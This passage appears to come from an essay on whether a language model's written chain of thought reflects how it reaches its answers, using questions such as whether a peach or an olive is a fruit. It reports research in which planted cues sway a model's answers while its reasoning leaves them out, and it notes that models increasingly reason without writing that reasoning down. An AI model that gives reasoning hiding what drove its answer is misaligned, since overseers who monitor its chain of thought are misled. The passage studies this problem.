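None of these experiments was designed around category questions, but easy category questions resemble the ones where models needed written reasoning least. Answering "Is a peach a fruit?" takes one remembered fact, so a model will probably have its answer before it writes anything. Asking for reasons first, which helped with prime numbers and senators, should make little difference. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that improvements in pretraining, the initial stage of text prediction, also make models better at reasoning without writing it down. More questions may therefore become easy in this sense.

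The olive is different because a model that would say "yes" with a probability of 0.7 has a weak initial belief, which its own reasoning is more likely to sway. The probability might rise to 0.95 if the chain of thought opens with botany, or fall to 0.2 if it opens with salads. Researchers could check this by measuring the probability of "yes" after each sentence. If they found such jumps, the written reasons would have the most influence on the questions the model answers inconsistently. The choice between botany and salads might still come from a random draw, which the reasons would not mention.

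The reasons a model gives for its answer about the peach may be accurate even if it settled on the answer before writing them. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that how much reasoning influences an answer does not show whether the reasoning is faithful. They planted cues, such as a professor's opinion, and examined cases where the model gave the suggested answer. When distilled models' reasoning did not mention the cue, it often still raised the probability of that answer. Reasoning models sometimes mentioned the cue, although the probability had been high from the start and the reasoning barely changed it.

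A model that is certain to answer "yes" when asked whether a peach is a fruit might mention the stone because the stone affected the answer, or only because textbooks mention it. In either case, a probe could predict the "yes" before the model writes it.
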